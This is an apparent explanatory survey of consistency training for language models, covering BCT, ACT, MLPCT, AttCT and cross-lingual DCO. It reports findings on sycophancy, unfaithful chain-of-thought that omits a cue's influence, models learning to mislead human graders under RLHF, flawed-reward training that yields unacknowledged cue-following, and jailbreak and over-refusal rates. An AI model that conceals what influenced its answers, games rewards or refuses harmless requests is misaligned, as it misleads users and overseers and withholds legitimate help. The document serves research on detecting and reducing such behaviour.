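Every cue in the training was a user's suggestion about the answer, but the wording and position in the prompt varied. GPT-4 wrote 64 paraphrases. Some cues were negative, such as a remark that the answer might not be "Yes".

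For most of the biases, the test set consisted of 600 other questions, 150 each from TruthfulQA, LogiQA (logic), MMLU (academic and professional exams) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). The hindsight and option-order biases needed separate tasks. In the tests, the cues always pointed to a wrong answer.

Their main measure is the biased reasoning rate:

biased reasoning rate = how often the model gives the cued wrong answer on wrapped prompts − how often the original model gives that answer on clean prompts

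GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer suggested by the user 35.5% of the time, and gave the same answer 12.5% of the time without the suggestion. Subtracting the second figure from the first removes mistakes that match the cue by chance, and leaves a rate of 23%. After BCT, the model gave the suggested answer 15.6% of the time, or about 3% after the subtraction.

| Bias | GPT-3.5 | Self-training control | BCT |
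|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| A wrong answer appears as the model's own earlier reply | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| The same question appears earlier with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Black squares mark the right answers in examples, then a wrong one | 52% | 34% | 21% |
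| Examples judge bets by their outcomes instead of their odds | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Prompt includes an irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Order in which two texts appear for comparison | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight biases not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

For "Are you sure?" and the order of texts, the figures show how often the model changed its answer, with no subtraction.

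On the eight biases not used in training, the average fell by 16 points with BCT and by 5 points with the control, so almost a third of the improvement may have come from the extra fine-tuning alone. BCT still did better than the control on every bias except order.

BCT hardly reduced the argument and order biases. Chua and colleagues suggest that a model given an argument may copy its flawed steps, whereas most of the other cues only fix its attention on one option. When the bias comes from the order of two texts, the prompt contains no added remark to ignore. The texts also have to appear in some order, so there is no clean prompt, and BCT could not train against this bias directly.

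Varying the wording of the suggestion helped BCT generalize to other biases. Training with a single version reduced biased reasoning on those biases by 20%, compared with 37% in the main experiment. The amount of BCT data mattered much less. The reduction was still 34% when BCT data made up only 2% of a set of 100,000 examples.

Accuracy on clean prompts fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, and the control scored 61.1%. Accuracy fell more, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require the model to go along with a user's apparent mistakes, such as copying text that contains small errors. The control scored 49.5% on these tasks. Chua and colleagues think the model had begun to ignore instructions that merely looked misleading.

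### Errors that a human grader would miss

BCT can also change a model's reasoning even when the wrapped examples contain no reasoning. Chua and colleagues trained a version on wrapped prompts with only direct answers as targets, mixing in a few clean examples of reasoning so the model would not lose the skill. When they tested it with reasoning, its average rate on the biases not used in training was 29.9%, compared with 26.6% for BCT with reasoning. They take this as a sign that similar mechanisms bias a model's direct answers and its written reasoning.

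Some biased reasoning is easy to spot because it contradicts the model's answer. When asked what is most likely to strengthen economic growth, GPT-3.5 once wrote that a falling stock of capital goods was unlikely to do so, and then chose that option. The correct option was investment tax credits. In another response, it made the same error but supported it coherently, arguing that a falling stock can mean that businesses are investing in newer and more efficient technology.

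Chua and colleagues read 439 responses to MMLU questions in which a model had given the cued wrong answer. They rated each response's coherence from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced it, and counted a 4 or 5 as coherent. Coherent biased reasoning made up 27.2% of all responses from GPT-3.5, 21.9% of those from the control model and 15.1% of those from the BCT model. Some of these would be ordinary mistakes that happened to match the cue, so the 15.1% overstates the bias that remained.

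A grader can catch an incoherent response by comparing its steps with its conclusion, but needs to know the subject to catch one that is coherent but wrong. GPT-3.5 was asked which branch of Judaism, founded by Zacharias Frankel, is known for "Positive-Historical Judaism". The model described four branches, noted that Reconstructionism stresses historical context, and chose it. The correct answer is Conservative Judaism, but a grader who didn't already know that couldn't tell from the reasoning.

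Training on human approval can make this problem worse, because a grader who finds a wrong answer convincing will reward it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that such training raised human approval in question answering and programming but barely improved correctness. People also became more likely to mark wrong outputs as correct, and to do so confidently.

BCT needs no expert grader because it does not involve judging either response. A developer who knows nothing about oil and plants can still see that an irrelevant remark reversed the model's argument.

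### Consistency and faithful explanation

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what led the model to its answer. Chua and colleagues argue that unfaithful explanation is a form of inconsistency. In practice, they count an explanation as faithful if a reader can use it to correctly predict how the model will behave on other relevant inputs.

Someone who reads GPT-3.5's reasoning about oil spills on a prompt without the biasing cue would expect it to choose A even if a user suggested B. When a user did suggest B, it chose B, so its explanation on the first prompt conflicts with its behaviour on the second. If training removes such conflicts, people can predict the model better from its explanations. On this view, explanations must be consistent to be faithful, but they need not be correct.

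The argument is sound for the prompts the training compares, but a model can be consistent across those prompts and still be influenced by something it doesn't report. Suppose a model always chooses the first option and then invents reasons for it. A user's suggestion doesn't change its response, so BCT has nothing to correct, yet the explanation leaves out the real cause. The order bias shows that this problem occurs in practice. After BCT, swapping two texts still changed the model's preference 49% of the time, and none of the 15 explanations Chua and colleagues checked for this bias mentioned the order.

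One recommendation is to train on a wider range of inputs. This would help, but someone has to think of each influence before the training can test for it.

A model can make its explanation match its behaviour either by ignoring the cue or by admitting that it followed the cue, but BCT trains it only to ignore the cue. The model wrote the saved responses without seeing a cue, so they never mention one. Training on them therefore makes the model less likely to mention the cue, even when the cue still affects its answer and mentioning it would be honest.

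Chua and colleagues checked 1,040 biased responses by hand and found that models almost never mentioned the cue, before or after training. When the cue was a suggested answer, GPT-3.5 mentioned it in 4% of 84 responses and the BCT model in none of 42, though both samples are small.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested the effect directly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT OSS 20B. They looked only at questions where adding a cue had switched the model's answer to the cued option. BCT substantially reduced how often the models mentioned the cue on these questions, even for kinds of cue not used in training. A control trained without cues mentioned them about as often as the original model.

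Part of this decline could be an artefact. The models' answers vary at random, so some switches would have happened without the cue, and in those cases there is no influence to mention. If BCT prevents many of the switches the cue causes, random switches make up more of the remainder, and mentions become rarer even if the model mentions every cue that influenced it. This can't easily explain the result for GPT OSS 20B, where mentions fell even though BCT did not significantly reduce the average rate of switching on the untrained biases.

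Imran and colleagues propose a method that scores only the final answer, called rate matching consistency training (RMCT). It samples many responses to both prompts, measures how often each prompt produces the cued answer, and rewards each response to the wrapped prompt by

r = −(p_wrapped − p_clean)(T − p_wrapped)

Here T is 1 if the response gives the cued answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives the cued answer 40% of the time on the wrapped prompt and 5% on the clean one. A response with the cued answer then gets −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and any other response gets −0.35 × −0.40 = +0.14. A response that mentions the user's remark and rejects it gets the same reward as one that never mentions it.

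RMCT reduced switching on the untrained biases as much as BCT did in Llama and more than BCT did in GPT OSS 20B. It did not significantly reduce mentions of any of those cues. Mentions of the trained cue did fall in GPT OSS 20B, so scoring only the answer does not fully prevent training from reducing such mentions.

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, show why it can matter whether a model reports a cue. They compared BCT with verbalization fine-tuning, which trains a model on reasoning that mentions a cue's influence. They then used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give the wrong answers that cues pointed to, as a flawed reward might do by accident. The table gives averages for cues not used in the first stage of training.

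| First stage of training | Cue influence reported, before the flawed reward | All responses with unreported influence, before | All responses with unreported influence, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 9% | 88% |
| BCT | 4% | 2.5% | 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% | 6% | 6% |

Before training with the flawed reward, BCT gave the best result because the model rarely followed a cue. After that training, all three models followed the cues almost every time, and the BCT model acknowledged doing so only 1% of the time. Which method is safer depends on whether later training is likely to make following cues useful again.

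The same definition of faithfulness can serve as a training objective. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that allows a second model to predict the first model's answer to a changed prompt. The first model may still defer to a supposed Stanford professor, but its reasoning must cite the professor's opinion as an influence if and only if it was one. This training raised the second model's score for detecting the influence of cues by about 35 points. The improvement did not carry over to cues against an option.

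Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation which omits a cue may just be incomplete, since any short account of a model's computation leaves things out. They repeatedly sampled responses to questions where a hint changed the answer. With 16 samples, Gemma 3 4B mentioned a professor's hint at least once almost 90% of the time. Two Llama models stayed below 50%, and extra samples made little difference when the hint was a black square or hidden in the prompt's formatting.

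This is a good reason not to treat every omission as concealment. But someone who reads a single response still can't tell that the hint changed the answer, so the explanation fails the test that Chua and colleagues use.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that tests of this kind measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness to the model's inner workings, because they only compare a model's outputs with each other.

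Consistency can overstate how much a model's explanation helps someone predict its answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures this help by comparing how well other models predict a model's answers with and without its explanation. Suppose a cue changes 23% of a model's answers before BCT and 3% afterwards. Someone who always guesses that the cue will make no difference would be right 77% of the time before training and 97% afterwards, without reading the model's reasoning. BCT would therefore make the model easier to predict even if its explanations became no more informative.

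### Whether the biases have a common cause

Using BCT to train against a user's suggestion also cut the black-square bias from 52% to 21%, while the control cut it only to 34%. This suggests that the biases share a cause, such as a tendency to favour whichever option the prompt singles out.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found direct evidence for this in other models. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a prompt to another. Their cues were a suggested answer, a planted earlier answer, an irrelevant fact and an example with a wrong label. When a cue had made a model abandon a correct answer, they reset eight heads to their outputs on the clean prompt. This reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers in three models, while resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In two models, they chose the heads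 without using one type of cue, and resetting those heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the changes that cue caused.

The common cause may be limited to multiple-choice questions, where a cue can point to an answer letter. The same heads contributed only modestly to free-form answers. In a larger model, Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

One remedy can also reduce several biases that have different causes. BCT may teach a model to disregard any text around the question, which would protect it against many cues however each one works. This would explain why the order bias did not improve and why the model got worse at copying a user's mistakes. The explanation fits the argument bias less well, because that bias also comes from added text but barely changed.

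Later experiments make the transfer look less dependable. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found that BCT made GPT OSS 20B more likely to follow a planted earlier answer. It barely changed how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded to new kinds of cue when tested with direct answers. Cues naming the correct answer also lost about as much influence as misleading ones, so the training had not taught the models to judge whether a cue was right.

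Although BCT taught GPT-3.5 to resist a user's opinion, it did not make the model less sensitive to the wording of a question. Chua and colleagues gave the model ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions and measured the spread of its answers by their entropy, which is zero when all ten agree. Seven answers of A, two of B and one of C would give 1.16 bits. The average was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after either BCT or the control training.

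## Training internal activations to match

BCT only compares a model's responses. If a model stops repeating a user's suggestion after BCT, the suggestion may no longer affect how the model processes the question, or it may still do so and the model may have learned to compensate before it answers. To tell these cases apart, researchers look at activations, the numbers a model computes on the way from the prompt to the answer. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the activations themselves.

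A model's activations depend on the prompt, while its parameters stay the same. As the model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, it keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this list as input and adds to it. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens, and then the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final token into a score for each possible next token. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token.

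A token's activations depend only on that token and the tokens before it. If a user's remark comes before a question, the question's tokens are the same as in the clean prompt, but their activations differ because attention heads have carried information from the remark into them. ACT is designed to remove these differences.

### Activation patching

ACT grew out of an experimental technique called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting some of a model's activations with ones saved from a run on a different input and observing how the output changes.

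*PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example. A model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and one token with the activation saved from the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the model now leans toward "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If the answer stays the same, the relevant information is elsewhere.

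Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced ACT in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They first used patching to check whether matching activations would reduce sycophancy. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, MMLU questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. As the model read each wrapped prompt, they replaced its activations at every layer with those from the clean prompt, then let it respond normally. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without patching. When they patched only layer 20, it did so 65% of the time, so they decided to train all the layers.

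Irpan and colleagues attribute the remaining 14% to factual errors or to the model using the remark while writing its response. Factual errors alone could explain nearly all of it. Gemma 2 2B answers 61% of the questions correctly with no suggestion, so if its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would pick each one about 13% of the time.

The paper's text describes patching at every token of the prompt, but its diagram shows patching only at the tokens at the end that both prompts share. If the text is right, patching removed almost every trace of the remark, so the 86% is best read as an upper limit on what training could achieve.

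Patching can't be used as a defence because it needs the clean prompt, and a real user sends only the wrapped one. ACT trains the model to produce the same activations without patching.

### The ACT loss

As before, let x be the clean prompt and x′ the wrapped prompt. The loss is the average, over layers l and tokens t, of

‖h(x′, l, t) − h₀(x, l, t)‖²

Here h is the residual stream in the model being trained, and h₀ is the same for the original model. The double bars and the square stand for squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in h and h₀. For example, the squared distance between (3, 1) and (1, 1) is 2² + 0² = 4.

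The target h₀(x) is frozen, so training can only move the wrapped activations toward the clean ones. If both could move, the model could lower the loss by moving the clean activations toward the wrapped ones. Freezing the target prevents this and a collapse like MedGemma's, but the target is only as good as the original model's behaviour on clean prompts. When *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* applied ACT to models that were already sycophantic, their sycophancy rose by 18.8 percentage points on average.

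The average covers only the shared suffix, the longest run of identical tokens at the end of the two prompts. Suppose the clean prompt is "What is 2 + 2? (A): 4 (B): 5", and the wrapped prompt puts "A math expert usually answers (B)." in front of it. The added sentence has no counterpart in the clean prompt, so ACT compares activations only for the question. Irpan and colleagues first tried training at all token positions, but the model's behaviour diverged, and training on the suffix was more stable.

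This restriction has two weaknesses. If the cue comes after the question, the shared suffix may be only a few tokens long. And even if the activations match perfectly on the suffix, the cue can still affect the answer, because attention heads can draw on the cue's tokens while the model writes its answer.

ACT trains only on prompts, so unlike BCT it needs no saved responses. Even slight training pressure on activations can change behaviour a great deal, so Irpan and colleagues multiplied the loss by 0.0001.

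### Results on sycophancy and refusals

Irpan and colleagues compared ACT with BCT on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the models on Chua and colleagues' training questions and tested them on MMLU. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer the user suggested, and its accuracy when there was no suggestion.

| Model | Avoids suggestion: original | ACT | BCT | Accuracy: original | ACT | BCT |
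|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 58.6% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

The two methods did about equally well on the Gemma models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gain from ACT was within the margin of error, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points. ACT also did much worse than patching. On Gemma 2 2B, ACT gained 15 points and patching gained 37. Training only the second half of the layers gained 11 points.

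BCT worked much better with the model's own responses than with an older model's. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on the responses that GPT-3.5 had written for Chua and colleagues, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it became more sycophantic. They also tried DPO, which trains a model to prefer one response over another, using the clean response as the preferred one. DPO gave the best resistance on Gemma 2 2B, at 72.0%, but lowered Gemini's resistance from 86.0% to 73.0%.

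BCT made the model refuse more harmful requests than ACT did, but also more harmless ones. The original Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 57.5% of harmful requests in two sets of jailbreak prompts. ACT reduced this to 38.1% and BCT to 5.7%. The share of harmless but harmful-looking requests that the model answered fell from 93.8% to 88.3% with ACT and to 75.5% with BCT. Using both methods together gave almost the same results as BCT alone.

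The trade-off was milder on Gemma 3 27B. ACT reduced the share of harmful requests the model answered from 66% to 48%, with no loss on harmless ones. BCT reduced it to 15%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 95% to 91%. The harmless sets contain fewer than 200 requests in total, so small differences mean little. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) found that ACT often protected refusals better than BCT in five models that reason before answering. It also found that ACT's effect was roughly a shift of the activations in one direction.

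### The same answers from different internal states

ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, so they might have been making the same change inside the model. To test this, Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with each method and tracked both losses. BCT increased the distance between clean and wrapped activations, even though it improved the model's behaviour. ACT kept that distance low but barely reduced BCT's loss.

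A toy model shows how BCT can do this. Suppose the residual stream contains two numbers, and the model's score for the correct answer is their sum. The clean prompt gives (3, 1), with a score of 4, and the wrapped prompt gives (1, 1), with a score of 2. ACT would move (1, 1) toward (3, 1). BCT only has to raise the score to 4, and could do so by moving the wrapped state to (1, 3). The scores would then match, but the squared distance from the clean state would double from 4 to 8.

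ACT can restore the right choice without making the saved response much more likely, because BCT's loss depends on the probability of every word in that response, while the sycophancy test measures only which option the model chooses. ACT's loss also weights all differences in activations equally, whether or not they affect the answer. In the toy model, (2.5, 1.5) and (2.5, 0.5) are equally far from the clean state, but the first gives the clean score of 4 and the second gives 3.

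A model can learn to answer as if a remark were absent even though the remark still affects how it processes the question. Matching answers are therefore weak evidence that the model's internal processing matches. After BCT, the remark may still activate the old association with the suggested answer, but something else in the network may now outweigh it.

The rise in distance does not prove that this happened. If Irpan and colleagues measured distance from the original model's clean activations, as ACT's loss does, then fine-tuning that shifted the activations on every prompt would increase it, even if the trained model's own clean and wrapped activations had not moved apart. A model with unified knowledge can also have different activations on clean and wrapped prompts, because it must represent a user's suggestion somewhere to compare it with that knowledge and reject it.

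Matching activations don't prove that a model's knowledge is unified either. Suppose a model is asked which network originally aired *Zoey 101*. In English it answers Nickelodeon unless the user suggests MTV, but in any other language it answers MTV. ACT on English prompts could make the activations with and without the suggestion identical. The model could still associate the show with MTV, and still answer MTV when asked in another language.

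### Matching other parts of a layer

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried two more internal targets in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. One is MLP consistency training (MLPCT), which matches the activations inside each MLP. Its loss is one minus the cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitudes. For example, (3, 1) and (6, 2) point the same way, so their loss is zero.

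Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches where the model's attention goes. At each token, an attention head divides its attention between that token and the earlier ones, in shares that add up to 100%. AttCT compares the shares p on the clean prompt with the shares q on the wrapped prompt using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

½ D(p ‖ m) + ½ D(q ‖ m)

Here D is the KL divergence and m is the average of p and q. This measure stays finite even if a head gives a token some attention in one prompt and none in the other. As in ACT, the target for both methods comes from the original model's run on the clean prompt.

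Gautam and colleagues trained five models with each of the four methods to resist suggested answers. The table gives the biased reasoning rate after training as a percentage of its original level on two sets of questions. The last column shows how often the models agreed with a user on a separate set of questions, mostly about opinions. A rate of 50% would mean no sycophancy.

| Method | Bias remaining, held-out questions | Bias remaining, MMLU | Agreement with users |
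|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| BCT | 78% | 95% | 78% |
| ACT | 4% | 3% | 80% |
| MLPCT | 19% | 10% | 84% |
| AttCT | 2% | 9% | 84% |

The internal methods removed nearly all the bias toward suggested answers, but the models sided with users most of the time on the separate set of prompts. Training internal states to match on one kind of prompt did little to change behavior on a closely related kind. BCT's lower average on the separate set comes mostly from one model, Gemma 3 27B, whose agreement rate fell from 92% to 46%.

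BCT did far worse on suggested answers here than it did for Irpan and colleagues, possibly in part because of the training settings. Irpan and colleagues searched for a good learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) for every method, while Gautam and colleagues describe tuning only their two new methods.

The internal methods were less effective on refusals. AttCT did best, reducing the average share of harmful requests answered from 27% to 23%, but it raised the share on Qwen3-4B from 4% to 25%.

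### A common direction

Gautam and colleagues ran the original and trained versions of Gemma 3 4B on the same 300 prompts to see what each method had changed. For each method, they averaged the difference between the trained and original activations to get the direction in which training moved the model's internal state.

The three internal methods had moved the model's activations in similar directions. At layer 13, their average cosine similarity was about 0.75 for the output of the attention heads and 0.79 for the output of the MLP, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. BCT's direction was almost unrelated to theirs at layer 13 and partly opposed at layer 28, with similarities between −0.22 and −0.45. Ordinary fine-tuning on instructions did not produce the direction these methods shared, so it does not come from fine-tuning in general. Training with any one of the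 three internal methods also lowered the losses of the other two, while BCT mostly lowered only its own, much as Irpan and colleagues had found.

The shift seems to cause the improvement. Gautam and colleagues took questions on which the original model chose the suggested answer and the ACT model chose the correct one. Copying a single activation from layer 26 of the ACT model's residual stream into the original model corrected 78% of these answers.

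However, by that layer the residual stream may already contain most of the answer, so copying it could transfer the result of the correction without showing where the correction happens. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) also shows that patching one place at a time cannot detect some kinds of interaction between places. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a complete causal mechanism.

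A shift in much the same direction across hundreds of unrelated questions suggests a general habit, such as giving less weight to a user's suggestion, rather than many separate repairs to the model's knowledge. Such a habit would work well when pressure to agree overrides what the model knows, but it would not help a model that holds two conflicting associations about a fact.

### Transfer between problems

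If training teaches a general habit, it should also affect problems it did not target. Gautam and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B. BCT on refusals reduced the model's bias toward suggested answers by 58%, although the training data contained no such suggestions. Oddly, it did not improve refusals. The model answered 49% of harmful requests before training and 51% after.

Gemma models also write replies that resemble distress when a user keeps rejecting their answers. Gautam and colleagues had a second model rate this distress from 0 to 10 over 20 rounds of rejection on mathematical puzzles. The original model averaged 4.50. BCT reduced the average to 0.54 when the training targeted distress, and to 0.81 when it targeted refusals. ACT, MLPCT and AttCT raised the average to between 5.31 and 6.11, even when the training targeted distress.

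The internal methods probably failed because they had no suitable state to copy. The clean prompt contained only the puzzle, so most of the long conversation in the wrapped prompt had no counterpart in it. BCT avoided this problem because its target was a calm reply, which the model could learn to produce from any internal state. Internal matching is therefore best suited to problems caused by a short piece of text that can be removed without changing the rest of the prompt.

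Training on one problem sometimes made another worse. MLPCT on suggested answers raised the average distress score to 5.91. BCT on distress made the model 14.4 points more likely to accept an argument for a wrong option. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to engage politely with disagreement, which is a good response to a rejection without an argument but a bad one to a misleading argument.

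They also report that BCT on distress made the model answer 87% of harmful requests, up from 49%. However, an appendix gives these figures as the share of requests the model refused, which would be a large improvement. Until someone resolves the contradiction, this result can't count as evidence either way.

BCT had its most striking success on a split in behavior that Gautam and colleagues had created deliberately. They fine-tuned three models on reckless advice about extreme sports, always with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that described the harmful trait. The models then behaved well without the system prompt but gave harmful answers to between 29% and 40% of test questions with it.

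They then applied BCT, using the system prompt as the cue and the model's own answers without it as the targets. Harmful answers fell to almost zero. The improvement extended to paraphrases of the system prompt and to indirect descriptions of the trait, which produced harmful answers at most 3% of the time. Further training on ordinary instructions had a much smaller effect.

This is some evidence that BCT can carry behaviour from one context into others outside the training. But after the same procedure with harmful medical or financial advice, the most openly malicious system prompt still brought out harmful answers.

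### The risk of ignoring relevant context

All four methods treat any effect of the added text as an error. This is right for an irrelevant remark, but added text can also be evidence. Suppose the clean prompt asks whether a patient can take penicillin, and the wrapped prompt adds that the patient once had a severe allergic reaction to it. Training on this pair with ACT would push the model toward the internal state it would have without knowing about the allergy. A careful developer would leave out such a pair, but a model trained on thousands of irrelevant remarks might still learn to discount whatever comes before a question.

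Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much, and that their tests were not exhaustive. Their accuracy results are weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because the MMLU questions came with no added text that the model needed to use.

Gautam and colleagues found a clearer case. Biographical notes in a prompt can lead a model to answer as the person they describe. The researchers trained a Gemma model to resist this for one notorious figure, then tested it with notes about 20 harmless figures, such as Marie Curie. The original model took on the figure's identity 97% of the time, but after BCT or MLPCT it never did. This would be a problem for a teacher who wanted the model to play Marie Curie for a class. The model also answered ethical questions after these notes, and MLPCT lowered the ratings of its answers from 90 to 60 out of 100. After ACT or AttCT,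 the model still took on a harmless figure's identity about half the time, and its answers were rated 96 and 98, respectively.

The tests of suggested answers cannot reveal this kind of damage, since both groups used only wrong suggestions.

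## Agreement between languages

A translated question shares almost no tokens with the original, so ACT would have no common suffix for matching activations. Neither version is obviously the clean prompt. English is usually a model's strongest language, but its answers to some factual questions may be more accurate in another, so training needs a way to determine which answer to change. Direct consistency optimization (DCO) combines the answer distributions of both languages and trains the model to bring each closer to the combined distribution.

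### Where the answer gets lost

A model might correctly name Buddhism as Thailand's main religion when asked in English, but answer wrongly when asked in Swahili. It may fail to connect the Swahili name with the country, fail to retrieve the fact, or retrieve the fact but fail to express it in Swahili.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the first possibility in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*. They asked 12 models to translate the names of the subject and answer in 2,619 facts between 17 languages. When a model could translate neither name in either direction, it gave the correct answer in both languages less than 10% of the time. But Gemma 3 12B could translate at least one of these names in more than 99% of cases, and it still answered correctly in both languages only 64% of the time.

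Adding the subject's English name to the question increased agreement between languages, especially for models trained mostly on English. Of the facts OLMo 2 13B answered correctly in at least one of two languages, the share it answered correctly in both rose from 39% to 55%.

To study the later steps, researchers use the logit lens, which turns the activations at a middle layer into word predictions, as if the model had stopped there. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada. The English word "Ottawa" was the top prediction in the middle layers, but the model's final answer was the Chinese word for Toronto. When they replaced the last layers with a linear function fitted to questions the model had answered correctly, average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1%.

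Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, found that this last step accounts for a minority of errors. Llama 3.2 3B answered 21.3% of their questions correctly. In 21.7% of its errors, the right English answer appeared in the middle layers and was then lost, while in the other 78.3% it never appeared. The two studies' results differ partly because Wang, Adel and colleagues looked at errors on facts the model knew in English, while some errors in *Paths Not Taken* may come from facts the model did not know in any language.

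Ignorance can't explain all of those errors, though. When asked only to translate the answer words, the same model got 56.1% of them right. Lu and colleagues added two fixed vectors to its activations, one to encourage translation and one to encourage recall. The vectors contained no information about individual facts, but accuracy rose by 19 points on average.

Much of the disagreement between languages seems to arise because the model has the information, but some questions don't bring it out. The problem is usually worse for languages unlike English. In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) found lower consistency for languages from other families, and especially for languages with other scripts.

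Swahili uses the Latin script, but many models handle it poorly. Most models in the DCO experiments do no better than random guessing on exam questions translated into Swahili. Such models may be too weak in Swahili for their answers to be evidence of what they believe.

### Measuring agreement with RankC

The usual measure of agreement between languages is RankC, which compares how a model ranks the same list of candidate answers in each language. Suppose there are M candidates. For each j from 1 to M, let P(j) be the share of the top j candidates that the two rankings have in common. Then

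RankC = Σ w(j) P(j), where w(j) = e^(M−j) / Σ e^(M−k)

The second sum runs over k from 1 to M, so the weights add up to 1. Agreement about the first choice counts most.

For example, a model might rank three candidates for the capital of Canada as Ottawa, Toronto, Montreal in English and Toronto, Ottawa, Montreal in Chinese.

| j | Top j in English | Top j in Chinese | P(j) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
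| 1 | Ottawa | Toronto | 0 | 0.665 |
| 2 | Ottawa, Toronto | Toronto, Ottawa | 1 | 0.245 |
| 3 | All three | All three | 1 | 0.090 |

RankC is 0.245 + 0.090 = 0.335, which papers usually report as 33.5. RankC ignores correctness, so it would be 100 if both rankings put Toronto first and agreed on the rest. It can't fall to zero, because the full lists always contain the same options. Two random rankings of four options score about 38 on average, so a score of 50 indicates much less agreement than it seems to.

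A model can get a higher RankC by giving answers that don't depend on the question. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested INCLINE, a method that adjusts a model's activations while it runs. In one test on MMMLU, a translated version of the MMLU exam questions, INCLINE raised the RankC of the model Aya Expanse by 26.5 points but lowered its accuracy by 27.2 points. With INCLINE, the model chose the same option letter nearly every time.

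### How DCO combines two languages

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, define agreement using a round trip between languages. An English question x is translated into Swahili, the model answers in Swahili, and the answer is translated back into English. The probability that this procedure ends with the answer y is r(y). If the translation is perfect, r(y) is the probability the model gives to the Swahili version of y when asked x in Swahili.

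The model is consistent if its direct English answers follow the same distribution as its round-trip answers, and if the same holds starting from Swahili. The definition allows one distribution to be sharper than the other, because the probability of a particular wording varies between languages. For example, Gemma 3 12B gives "Paris" a probability of 90% after "The capital of France is" but only 13% after the same phrase in German.

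Let p₀ be the original model's distribution over English answers and p the distribution in training. For each English question, the training aims to minimise

D(p ‖ p₀) − β Σ p(y) ln r(y)

The first term is the KL divergence, which penalises the model for drifting from its original answers. The second rewards it for answers that the round trip makes likely, and β sets the strength of that reward. Both terms are sums weighted by p(y), so they combine into

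Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / (p₀(y) r(y)^β)]

The quantities p₀(y) r(y)^β don't generally add up to 1. Call their total Z, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

p\*(y) = p₀(y) r(y)^β / Z

The objective then equals D(p ‖ p\*) − ln Z. Training can't change Z, because both p₀ and r come from the frozen original model. The KL divergence is zero only when p equals p\*, so p\* is the optimum.

When β is 1, the optimal probability of each answer to the English question is its English probability times the Swahili probability of its translation, divided by the sum of these products so that the results add up to 1. The calculation for the Swahili question uses the same two probabilities, so both languages end up with the same distribution.

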